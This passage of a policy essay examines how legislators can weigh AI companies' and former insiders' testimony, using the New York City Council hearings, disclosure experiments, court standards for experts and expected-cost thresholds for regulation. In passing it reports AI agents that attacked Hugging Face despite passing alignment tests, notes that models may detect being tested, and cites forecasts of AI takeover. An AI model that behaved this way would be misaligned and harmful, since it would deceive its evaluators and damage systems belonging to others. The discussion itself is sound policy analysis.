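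Anthropic and OpenAI's reluctance to discuss regulation under oath is weak evidence of bad faith, though it looks bad because both had spent that month calling for regulation. A national company may doubt that a city should regulate frontier models. Willingness to testify also doesn't necessarily mean a company supports regulation, since Meta, the only one that came willingly, has paid for super PACs that oppose state AI laws.

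A subpoena can help even a willing witness, because a confidentiality agreement with a former employer generally doesn't excuse anyone from a lawful order to testify. The hearing on October 5 lasted over ten hours and had 106 speakers, according to BetaNYC's *NYC Council hearing transcripts*. Three of them were former AI researchers. *'More likely than not that humanity loses control'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, formerly of OpenAI and Anthropic, came voluntarily, while Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, and Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, appeared remotely under subpoena.

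The most quoted contrast was about probability. Coxon thought it "more likely than not" that humanity would lose control of AI on its current path, and Turner put the chance of an AI takeover at about one in three. When Menin asked the company witnesses to quantify the worst-case risk, OpenAI's Morgan Dwyer said she didn't know, and that it didn't matter whether the chance was 1%, 10% or 20% because "none of these levels is remotely acceptable." Menin called this "flippant at best" (Izaguirre, 2026, *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council*).

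Dwyer had a point, because nobody can measure this probability and an oath doesn't make a guess more accurate. But the figure matters to legislators, since a rule that would be justified at 20% might not be at 0.01%. The former researchers' numbers are also opinions. The companies had an obvious reason not to offer their own, because any number could end up in a headline or a lawsuit. Legislators can therefore infer little from their silence about what they believe.

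Menin could have learned more by asking about another of Dwyer's statements, that companies should not train models unless they can make "an extremely strong case" for keeping them under human control. OpenAI presumably thought it was meeting that standard. A committee could ask a company for its written case for the model it is training when it testifies.

The contrast was more useful where the former employees described facts. *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026) gives the fullest account of what they said. The table adds an allegation by Devin Kim, a former SpaceXAI employee who testified at a follow-up hearing on October 16, and lists records that could settle each claim.

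| Witness | Claim | Records that could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Coxon | AI writes most of the code at these companies, and people no longer check it very carefully | The share of code changes that a person reviewed, and how long each review took |
| Kokotajlo | The agents that attacked Hugging Face had "reasonable-looking scores" on alignment tests | The test scores and their dates |
| Turner | Google signed a Pentagon deal before its policy staff finished reviewing the 25 pages of safeguards he had proposed | Dated emails and the signed contract |
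| Kim | Only three of SpaceXAI's 200 technical employees worked on safety training | Staff lists |

Because the companies' witnesses testified on the same day as the three researchers, members could put these claims to them. As the theory of opposed witnesses suggests, each side then had a reason to produce documents that helped it. But the witnesses had to know enough to answer. OpenAI sent its head of policy development, Google its director of AI and emerging tech policy, and Meta its policy director for legislation, according to Bot Mutiny's *SpaceX Agrees to Testify to NYC Council on AI Safety After Subpoena* (2026). Only Anthropic sent someone who ran technical work, Logan Graham, whose team tests the company's models for dangerous abilities.

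SpaceXAI agreed to appear at the follow-up hearing after the council threatened to go to court, and testified 18 days after the subpoena, far faster than Musk had for the SEC. It sent Gabriela Castillo Madrid, a government affairs manager. Kim alleges that the company fired him for raising safety concerns about Grok, its chatbot. Castillo Madrid testified under oath that she was unaware of his dismissal and his allegations, according to BKReader's *NYC Council Holds Follow-Up AI Safety Hearing on SpaceXAI*. She may well have been telling the truth, but a company can avoid disclosing information without committing perjury by sending a witness who doesn't have it.

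Under Rule 30(b)(6) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, one side in a lawsuit can list the topics it will ask the opposing company about, and the company must choose a witness and prepare that person to say what it knows about them. A committee could make the same demand in its invitations and subpoenas, or name the engineer it wants to hear.

Menin also checked a safety claim herself. She reported creating a sexualized image of herself with Grok within seconds and asked how that fitted with the company's "strict controls," according to The Riverdale Press' *‘Unable to produce answers to basic questions’* (2026). Castillo Madrid replied that the safety team could look into it. Menin's result was persuasive without relying on sworn testimony, and any legislator can run a similar test on a product already on sale.

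### Former insiders have interests too

Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that Coxon gave up his shares in Anthropic to leave, which gives his testimony more weight. But he has since become a leading voice for regulation, and public campaigners find it hard to admit overstating a problem. Kokotajlo runs the AI Futures Project, which would get less attention if AI seemed safe. Turner left Google over the deal he described. Kim is in a dispute with SpaceXAI and would look better if the council believed him. None of this makes their accounts false, and the same records could show whether they are true.

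Former employees' knowledge also goes out of date. Coxon had left Anthropic a month before he testified, but Kokotajlo had left OpenAI in 2024, two years before the attack on Hugging Face. He could speak from experience about OpenAI's culture at that time, but he was an informed outsider on the attack. Committees should ask former insiders which of their claims are based on what they witnessed.

Current employees know more but risk their jobs by speaking out. US law mostly protects whistleblowers who report a violation of the law, and much of what worries AI researchers is legal. SB 53 fills part of this gap by protecting employees who tell the authorities, or certain people within the company, about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. It also requires large developers to set up an anonymous reporting channel. But the whistleblower protection covers only employees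 whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. An engineer on another team who notices something alarming may not be protected.

One of Menin's bills would go further and pay whistleblowers a share of the fines that the city recovers from AI companies. The SEC already pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects in larger cases. A reward gives people a reason to exaggerate, but an accusation without evidence is unlikely to earn one, because whistleblowers get nothing unless the government wins money from the company. Rewards can't help when the conduct is legal, since there is no fine to share. If a paid whistleblower testifies, members should know about the payment, just as they should know about an executive's shares.

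### Does it help to disclose an interest?

The House of Representatives' "Truth in Testimony" rule has required witnesses to disclose some interests since 1997. Witnesses who don't represent a government must submit a résumé and list any federal grants or contracts related to the hearing's subject that they or the organization they represent received in the past three years. They must do the same for money from foreign governments. Since 2021 they have also had to state whether they are a director, officer or adviser of an organization with an interest in the subject. The committee should publish all this a day before the hearing, where practicable. The Senate has no equivalent rule covering all its committees.

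The rule was mainly meant to reveal government money, so it misses most commercial interests. Altman would have to disclose a Pentagon contract and his well-known position as an officer of OpenAI, but not how a licensing law would affect the company's sales, which bills it had lobbied on or which side it took. The rule reveals even less about witnesses who look independent. A professor whose laboratory depends on a Google grant would not have to mention it, and an investor with shares in ten AI startups could leave them out if he had no formal role in any of them.

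Broader disclosure of financial interests can backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to estimate the value of coins in several jars. The estimators saw each jar briefly from a distance and got advice from someone who had examined it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was accurate, while others earned more if it was high, and only some of the estimators advised by the second group knew about that incentive.

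Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16.50 on average. Those with a hidden conflict of interest suggested about $20, and those with a disclosed conflict about $24. Estimators who knew about the conflict discounted the advice by about $6 instead of $3, but this didn't make up for the extra $4 of exaggeration. Their estimates ended up slightly higher than those of estimators who didn't know, so disclosure hurt the estimators and benefited the advisers.

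Cain and colleagues suggest two reasons why the advisers exaggerated more. They may have expected listeners to discount their advice and inflated it to compensate, as the witness does in Crawford and Sobel's model. They may also have felt that exaggerating was fair once the listener had been warned. The listeners didn't know how much to subtract, even though they knew exactly what their advisers gained from and which way this would bias the advice. Legislators usually don't know that much, so this is a serious problem for committees.

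A coin jar is a long way from a Senate hearing. The advisers were students who would never meet their listeners again and faced no penalty for exaggerating. An executive has a reputation to protect, and rivals and journalists can contradict the testimony. Later experiments suggest when disclosure works better:

- In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people trusted advisers less after a disclosure but felt more pressure to follow their advice, since refusing seemed like an accusation. The pressure eased when the disclosure came from a third party, or when people could decide in private or change their minds later.
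- In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to have a conflict at all. When they had to disclose conflicts, more of them avoided having any.
- Bryan Church and Xi Kuang (2009) found that disclosure did more good when listeners could also punish bad advice.

Legislators mostly vote days or months after a hearing, when the witness is no longer in the room, so social pressure should affect them less than it affects a patient facing a doctor. The second finding applies more to academics and former officials than to AI companies, because a professor who hopes to testify can turn down a company's money, while a chief executive can't give up the company's interests.

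Committees could also use disclosures of interest to decide which claims to check. A member who hears that a witness would profit from a bill can't reliably judge how much to discount the testimony, but can ask for the documents behind the claim that matters most to those profits. To make this easier, staff should write the disclosure themselves from lobbying reports and share registers instead of letting the witness choose the wording.

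### Who gets invited?

These tools apply only to witnesses a committee decides to hear. In *How Are Politicians Informed?*, the largest study of that choice, Pamela Ban, Ju Yeon Park and Hye Young You collected data on 74,082 congressional hearings from 1960 to 2018, with 755,540 witnesses. They found that different types of witnesses provide different amounts of analytical information, so the choice of witnesses affects how much a committee can learn as well as which opinions it hears.

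According to Ban and colleagues, a committee's invitations to outside witnesses depend on what it wants from the hearing, its relations with the executive branch, and the capacity of Congress, including its staff. They find that partisanship affects how much committees turn to outsiders and which ones they choose. A chair who supports a bill has little reason to invite a witness whose testimony might help defeat it.

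Staff capacity also matters because finding a good independent witness takes time. For a hearing on the theft of model weights, for example, staff would have to read the research, call several specialists and find out who pays them. A company with a Washington office can offer a well-prepared witness the same afternoon. An overworked staff will probably accept, even if nobody on the committee favors the company.

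House rules let a committee's minority-party members call their own witnesses for at least one day of hearings on a subject if most of them ask in time. This guarantees a second side, but the minority, like the majority, chooses its witnesses for political reasons.

In September 2026, Senator Sanders invited Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face attack, to speak at a private briefing for senators. Nobody from an AI company was due to speak. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* describes the three speakers as having no direct stake in the rules, and contrasts the briefing with the Senate's AI Insight Forums of 2023, where technology executives discussed which rules they could accept.

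That is true of their finances, as far as anyone knows. But Tegmark co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for years for more caution, so senators could have predicted what he would tell them. Cotra was probably the most valuable guest, since she had examined evidence that the senators had not. On a panel made up only of critics, as on one made up only of executives, nobody has a reason to point out what the others left out.

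### Expertise of their own

Congress once had its own technology advisers in the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which it created in 1972 under a board of six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties. The office produced about 750 reports on subjects from acid rain to missile defense. Companies and their critics sat on its advisory panels and commented on drafts, but its own staff wrote the reports, so members could get the industry's knowledge without letting the industry write the conclusions. The reports usually set out the options and their consequences without recommending one.

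Congress stopped funding the OTA in 1995, the same year the new Republican House majority cut committee staff by about a third. Critics said the office duplicated other agencies' work and that its reports, which often took more than a year, could arrive after the vote. Some conservatives also thought it leaned left. The office had cost a little over $20 million a year. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent nearly that much on lobbying in the first nine months of 2026, though a dollar bought more in 1995.

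Congress never repealed the law that created the Office of Technology Assessment, so it could revive the office by funding it. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, has had a science and technology team since 2019 that does some of the same work. Experts in either office couldn't test a model unless the company gave them access. But they would know that a model's score means little if it detected that it was being tested, and they could suggest follow-up questions to members during testimony and tell the committee which logs to request.

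Slow reporting is a bigger problem for AI than it was for acid rain. A report that takes 18 months would describe models that few people still use. An office for AI would need to answer small questions, such as whether a witness's claim about a test matches the published result, within days, and keep long studies for subjects that change slowly, such as liability.

Government also struggles to hire people whom AI companies would pay far more. Outside groups have offered to pay for fellows to work in congressional offices, but these groups can also have financial ties to AI companies. Brendan Bordelon of Politico reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy, a foundation, was funding fellows who worked on AI policy in Congress. Its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic. Members who relied on the fellows to assess Anthropic's testimony needed to know who was paying the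 fellows' salaries, even if the advice was excellent.

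## Which tests of credibility should policymakers apply?

Even a committee with good advisers has to decide how much to believe a witness whose evidence it can't fully check. Judges have the same problem with expert witnesses, and US federal courts have a checklist for it.

The checklist comes from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), in which two families blamed a morning sickness drug for their children's birth defects. The Supreme Court told trial judges to keep unreliable expert testimony away from juries. According to the National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2011), judges should consider whether the expert's theory can be or has been tested, whether other scientists have reviewed it, and whether scientists generally accept it. They should also consider the method's error rate and the standards for using it. The list is flexible, and judges can add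 to it. The Manhattan Institute notes that peer review matters but doesn't settle whether testimony is reliable.

A judge who applies the Daubert standard either admits an expert's testimony or excludes it. If the judge excludes the plaintiffs' expert on a crucial issue, the plaintiffs can't win and usually never reach a jury, according to the Federal Judicial Center. A committee can hear every witness and give each one some weight, so it doesn't need a pass-or-fail test.

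Daubert's factors also concern methods more than motives. Courts expect each side to pay its experts, and mostly rely on the opposing lawyer to expose their bias. Committee members with five minutes each can't do that well, so they need to think about motives beforehand. They can borrow a question that the appeals court added when the Daubert case returned to it in 1995, which was whether the experts had formed their opinions through independent research or in order to testify.

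In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman listed ways for people without a judge's powers to assess experts. They can consider how well the experts answer each other's arguments, whether other experts agree, the experts' qualifications, the interests that might bias them and how often they have been right. Goldman was concerned with what to believe, so his list doesn't cover whether an expert's proposed remedy is any good.

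The eight tests below draw on both lists and on the theory and cases above. They are not an established standard, and nobody has measured how well they work as a set.

### Eight tests

The first test is whether the claim runs with or against the speaker's interest. As the Bayes example showed, a statement is strong evidence if the speaker would rarely make it when it was false, and people seldom tell lies that cost them money. A member could ask, "If we did what you want, what would happen to your sales, and to your rivals' sales?" A clever witness will describe the loss and leave out the gain. Amodei said in August that Anthropic tries "very hard to make proposals that disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies", according to Fortune (2026). Even if so, a rule that slows every frontier company can still help the one in front. Interests also change. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety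 legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, points out that the big US labs are warning of risk just as cheaper Chinese models erode their commercial edge.

The claim should also be specific enough to be proved wrong, because a witness who can't be shown to be wrong risks nothing by exaggerating. Policymakers should ask, "What would we see, and by when, if you were mistaken?" In his November essay, Amodei wrote that it was possible to build AI safely and that Anthropic would stop "if we ever came to believe differently". A committee should ask which test result would change his mind. A witness can get around this test by being precise about things that don't matter, as Campbell was about cigarette filters in 1994, or by forecasting only what might be possible. Amodei's botnet forecast was only that agents "could be capable of" taking over the internet, so a year without a takeover wouldn't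 prove him wrong.

If outsiders can see the evidence, the speaker's motives matter much less. For example, people could find out about the ozone layer without trusting DuPont. Members should ask, "Who outside your company has seen the raw results, and can they talk to us without your permission?" A company can still mislead by choosing the outsiders or what they see. Karpf doubts that embedded evaluators would stay independent, because he expects people who sit beside Anthropic's engineers, have the same skills and earn a fifth as much to apply for jobs there eventually. A ban on joining the company for a few years afterwards would reduce that temptation, though it might also make evaluators harder to recruit.

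Agreement from people without a commercial stake is useful because they have less reason to repeat a false claim. A useful question for a witness is, "Which experts who gain nothing from this bill disagree with you, and why?" An honest expert can usually name some, while a less honest witness may cite researchers the company pays, or several people who all relied on the company's own report. Rivals aren't disinterested either. Constantin (2026) reports in *Sam Altman* that Altman also promised to slow down without waiting for Congress, but OpenAI is another leading company that could benefit if everyone slowed down.

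A speaker who has given something up for a claim is more likely to believe it. Amodei writes that Anthropic has "at many points" given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz judges that the company sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has no choice. A committee could ask, "What did you give up, how much was it worth, and what were your plans before?" Unless the committee knows the earlier plans, a company can present an unavoidable delay as a sacrifice. A company can also argue that sacrifices are pointless. In a commentary on Amodei's essay, the education writer Stephen Downes cites Anthropic's argument that a pause by one lab would only change "who the front-runner is". That argument could be true even though it serves a front-runner's interests.

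Testimony is also more credible if the speaker said the same thing before the stake arose, since nobody can tailor an opinion to an interest they don't have yet, and if they say it to every audience. Policymakers can ask, "When did you first put this in writing, and what do you tell investors about it?" Companies that sell shares to the public have to describe their main risks and can be sued for misleading investors. But a witness can pass this test by using an old, general worry to support a new, specific proposal. Amodei worked on AI's risks long before he founded Anthropic, but he says in his September essay that slowing AI made little sense in 2023. His early record therefore supports his warning about the danger much more than his proposal to slow down.

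A witness's past claims are the best guide to how often they raise false alarms or give false comfort. Policymakers could ask, "Which of your predictions about AI's dangers was wrong, and what did you change afterwards?" But witnesses can choose which predictions to mention, and can say that their warning prevented the predicted disaster. A short record without accidents can also mislead. Casper and colleagues note that the space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. Nine successes are statistically compatible with a failure rate as high as 28%.

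Finally, policymakers should ask whether the remedy fits the danger, and whether one that favors the speaker less would work as well. Sincere people can still prefer the remedy that suits them. Policymakers should ask each witness, "Would you support this rule if it cost you more than your rivals?" Most will say yes, because they can accept such a rule in principle and then oppose every bill that contains it. A company can also propose something that sounds stricter than it is. The Next Web reports that OpenAI's September list included "mandatory alignment-evaluation gates before deployment". Whether that would restrain OpenAI depends on who decides if a model passes.

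### Three claims

The table applies the eight tests to three claims that AI companies have made to policymakers.

| Test | Frontier AI must be paced | Pre-release approval would cripple US companies | Distillation threatens national security |
|---|---|---|---|
| With or against the speaker's interest? | Both: it limits Anthropic's progress but could protect its lead | With: companies could sell new models sooner | With: restrictions would hurt competitors |
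| Specific enough to be proved wrong? | Partly: the botnet forecast has a date but only covers what agents "could" do | No: "disastrous" has no amount or date | Partly: Anthropic counted the accounts and exchanges but not the harm |
| Can outsiders see the evidence? | Partly: METR studied the Hugging Face attack, but most data on self-improvement is private | Partly: launch delays are public, but the US review rules aren't | Partly: Chinese papers are public, but the companies' logs aren't |
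| Do people without the stake agree? | Many agree about the danger, fewer about pacing | They are divided | US agencies agree, but relied partly on the companies |
| Has the speaker paid a price? | Some, but outsiders can't tell how much | No | Hardly any |
| Said before the stake arose, and to every audience? | The danger, yes; pacing, no | No: Altman proposed licenses in 2023 | No: the accusers were already competing with the accused |
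| How have past claims fared? | Poorly so far: GPT-2 was a false alarm, and Amodei's 2023 warning about biological attacks looks early | Little to go on: an 18-day block in 2026 didn't cripple Anthropic | Well on whether distillation happened; nobody has tested the claims about harm |
| Does the remedy fit? | Partly: pausing after a failed test would be easier to enforce | Poorly: deadlines for reviewers could limit delays without ruling out approval | Partly: stricter checks on customers would affect distillers more directly than chip controls |

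Policymakers should not judge testimony by counting how many tests it passes. Some of the tests overlap, since a witness who has lost something by making a claim was usually speaking against their own interest. A single piece of evidence that anyone can check may also outweigh failures on all the other tests.

The evidence for the danger is stronger than the evidence that pacing would reduce it. Pacing works only if researchers use the extra time to make AI safer, and Downes doubts that the proposed measures address the danger at all. A committee should ask Amodei what his researchers expect to learn from an extra year, and whether they could learn it by moving more people to safety work without slowing down.

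The claim that requiring prior approval would cripple US companies does worst on the tests. In 2023, Altman's "number one" recommendation for making AI safe was a licensing agency, according to GigaLaw's *OpenAI's CEO Reverses Course, Calls AI Regulation 'Disastrous'*. When he called prior approval disastrous in 2025, he explained that the best models need computing power, algorithms and data, according to a transcript on Coconote. He was right about that, but a committee can't work out from it how long a review would have to take before it did serious damage. Mowshowitz, in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, guessed that Altman was representing his business and trying to "fit in with the vibes."

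Altman's view of government reviews seems to depend on whether officials can block a release. *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes his June 2026 message to Congress as a pitch for "capacity to evaluate models rather than authority to block them." In September he called the government's voluntary review of Astra a "productive process", according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). Such reviews can give officials access to a model for up to 30 days before its release. OpenAI also endorsed compulsory outside reviews that month (CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). If a voluntary 30-day review is productive, making it compulsory can hardly be disastrous. The serious objection is that officials might refuse a release for bad reasons, or take much longer than 30 days.

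*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) discusses the one real example of a government block, the withdrawal of two Anthropic models. The block lasted 18 days, and the company still went public five months later. This doesn't prove that requiring approval is harmless, because a startup with one product might not survive 18 days without it, and foreign customers may now hesitate to rely on American models. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the arrangement that has since developed a de facto licensing system, but the administration hasn't said publicly which models it covers. If the administration published how long each review took, both sides would have to argue about real delays.

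Outside witnesses haven't settled the question either. Miriam Vogel, who heads EqualAI, told a House panel in September that effective governance doesn't slow innovation (Revell (2026), in *Effective AI governance doesn't slow innovation, AI expert tells House panel*). But Vogel's job is to promote AI governance, and a company that governs itself well could still lose months waiting for an official's approval. A company's position on a bill may not settle the question. Senate negotiators have drafted a bill that would let the government block unsafe models but would also override state AI laws (Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A company that thought approval was harmful might still support that bill to get rid of state laws.

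The evidence that distillation happened is good, but the evidence that it threatens national security is much weaker. A useful precedent is *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), in which the Supreme Court let judges reject an expert's opinion if there was too great a gap between the data and the conclusion. There is such a gap between Anthropic's figures on accounts and exchanges and the conclusion that distillation threatens national security.

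### How sure does a committee need to be?

None of the three claims is certain, but a committee may not need certainty. Casper and colleagues quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who came to think that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay".

How much proof a committee needs depends on the stakes. It should act when the probability of the danger times the harm exceeds the burden of acting. Judge Learned Hand used the same comparison in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor. He held that an owner is negligent if the burden of a precaution was less than the probability of an accident times the damage.

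Suppose a danger would do 20 units of harm and a rule that fully prevents it costs 1 unit. The rule is worth adopting if the danger is more than 5% likely, because 5% of 20 is 1. In most civil lawsuits, the plaintiff has to show that a claim is more likely true than not. A committee that used that standard here would ignore a 40% chance of the danger, even though the expected harm would be 8 times the cost of preventing it.

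Weak testimony can therefore change a decision when the committee is already close to acting. Suppose the committee thinks the danger is 4% likely and doesn't plan to act. It then hears the alarmist's warning from the Bayes example, which had a likelihood ratio of only 1.5. The warning raises the committee's estimate to about 6%, which is enough to justify the rule. If the committee had started at 1% or 20%, the same warning wouldn't have changed its decision.

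This calculation also shows why policymakers should judge the danger and the remedy separately. Few rules prevent all of the harm, and if a rule prevents only half of it, the threshold doubles to 10%. A rule that prevents a tenth of the harm isn't justified even when the danger is 40% likely, because the expected benefit is 0.8 and the cost is 1. If the rule prevents nine-tenths of the harm at the same cost, a 10% likelihood is enough to justify it, since the expected benefit is 1.8. A witness can therefore make a frightening and truthful case about the danger without giving the committee a reason to adopt the rule.

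A committee that rejects the rule in this example is acting as if the danger were less than 5% likely, whether or not it writes the number down. Casper and colleagues quote the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who call estimating the probability of risk from AGI "not meaningful" because there is no past data. They are right that nobody can tell 3% from 4%, but the committee only has to decide whether the danger is above or below 5%. If reasonable estimates run from 0.1% to 30%, it should try to find out more before choosing.

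### When to pay for a check first

A check is worth doing if it could change the decision. The figures in the table are for a check that is always right, with the harm still at 20 and the cost of the rule still at 1. With such a check, the committee adopts the rule only if the danger is real.

| Chance that the danger is real | Expected harm if the committee does nothing | Cost of acting now | Expected cost of the rule after a check | Most that the check is worth |
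|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.20 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| 5% | 1.00 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 30% | 6.00 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 90% | 18.00 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

The check is most valuable at the threshold, where the committee is least sure what to do. It adds little when danger is almost certain. It doesn't have to be perfect. At a 5% probability of danger, a check that catches 80% of real dangers and raises a false alarm in 10% of safe cases is still worth about 0.67.

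Waiting for a check is risky because the harm may come before the result. If the danger is 30% likely to be real, even a free check isn't worth waiting for when a real danger would have more than about a 12% chance of causing harm before the check is finished. In that case, the committee could adopt the rule temporarily and let it expire if the check finds nothing. Companies that call for more evidence should have to say what evidence they mean, who could collect it and how long it would take.

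Some laws can serve as checks on company testimony. Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a nutrition label requirement is a process rule. They argue that a lack of evidence can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule but is a reason to adopt a process rule, such as a duty to register models, report incidents or let outsiders assess risks.

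This is mostly right, because such rules usually cost much less than a ban and make later decisions better. They also deal with missing records, which a voluntary check can't. Casper and colleagues cite legal advice that warns companies against writing down dangers, since the documents could help someone sue them. A committee that asks such a company for its records may find none. Companies may object that process rules lead to stricter ones. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the new information persuaded lawmakers.

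### Inflated harm

A witness who can't persuade a committee that a danger is likely can exaggerate how bad it would be. Take the hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that Amodei feared from a botnet. Suppose the figure is $200 billion and a rule that would prevent it costs $10 billion. The rule is then worth adopting if the botnet is more than 5% likely. If the damage would really be $20 billion, the botnet would have to be more than 50% likely. A committee that thinks it is 10% likely would adopt the rule if it believed the $200 billion figure and reject it if it believed the $20 billion one, so exaggerating the harm tenfold has the same effect as exaggerating the probability tenfold. Exaggerated harm is also harder to expose, because no one has seen such an event.

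Often the figure is a real estimate of the worst case that the witness has presented as typical. If one botnet in ten would do $200 billion in damage and the rest $10 billion each, the average is $29 billion and the threshold rises to about 34%. Members should ask how likely each level of damage is, and get the answer from someone who doesn't profit from the rule.

Opponents of a rule can abuse the calculation in the same way by inflating the rule's cost. If a company persuades the committee that the $10 billion rule would cost $100 billion, the rule would need a 50% chance of preventing $200 billion in damage to be worthwhile, instead of 5%. Calling a rule "disastrous" has the same effect without giving a number. Members who ask Amodei how he arrived at hundreds of billions in damage should also ask Altman how much a month's delay would cost.

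The calculation fails when a witness claims that the harm is practically infinite, as with human extinction. Any rule then seems justified, however unlikely the danger, and so does the opposite rule. One witness can say that building AI quickly risks extinction, and another that building it slowly would let a dictatorship build it first, with the same result. The committee therefore has to ask how much each policy would change the chance of catastrophe, and what evidence supports that estimate. Detailed testimony about extinction helps the committee very little if the witness can't explain how the proposed rule would make it less likely.
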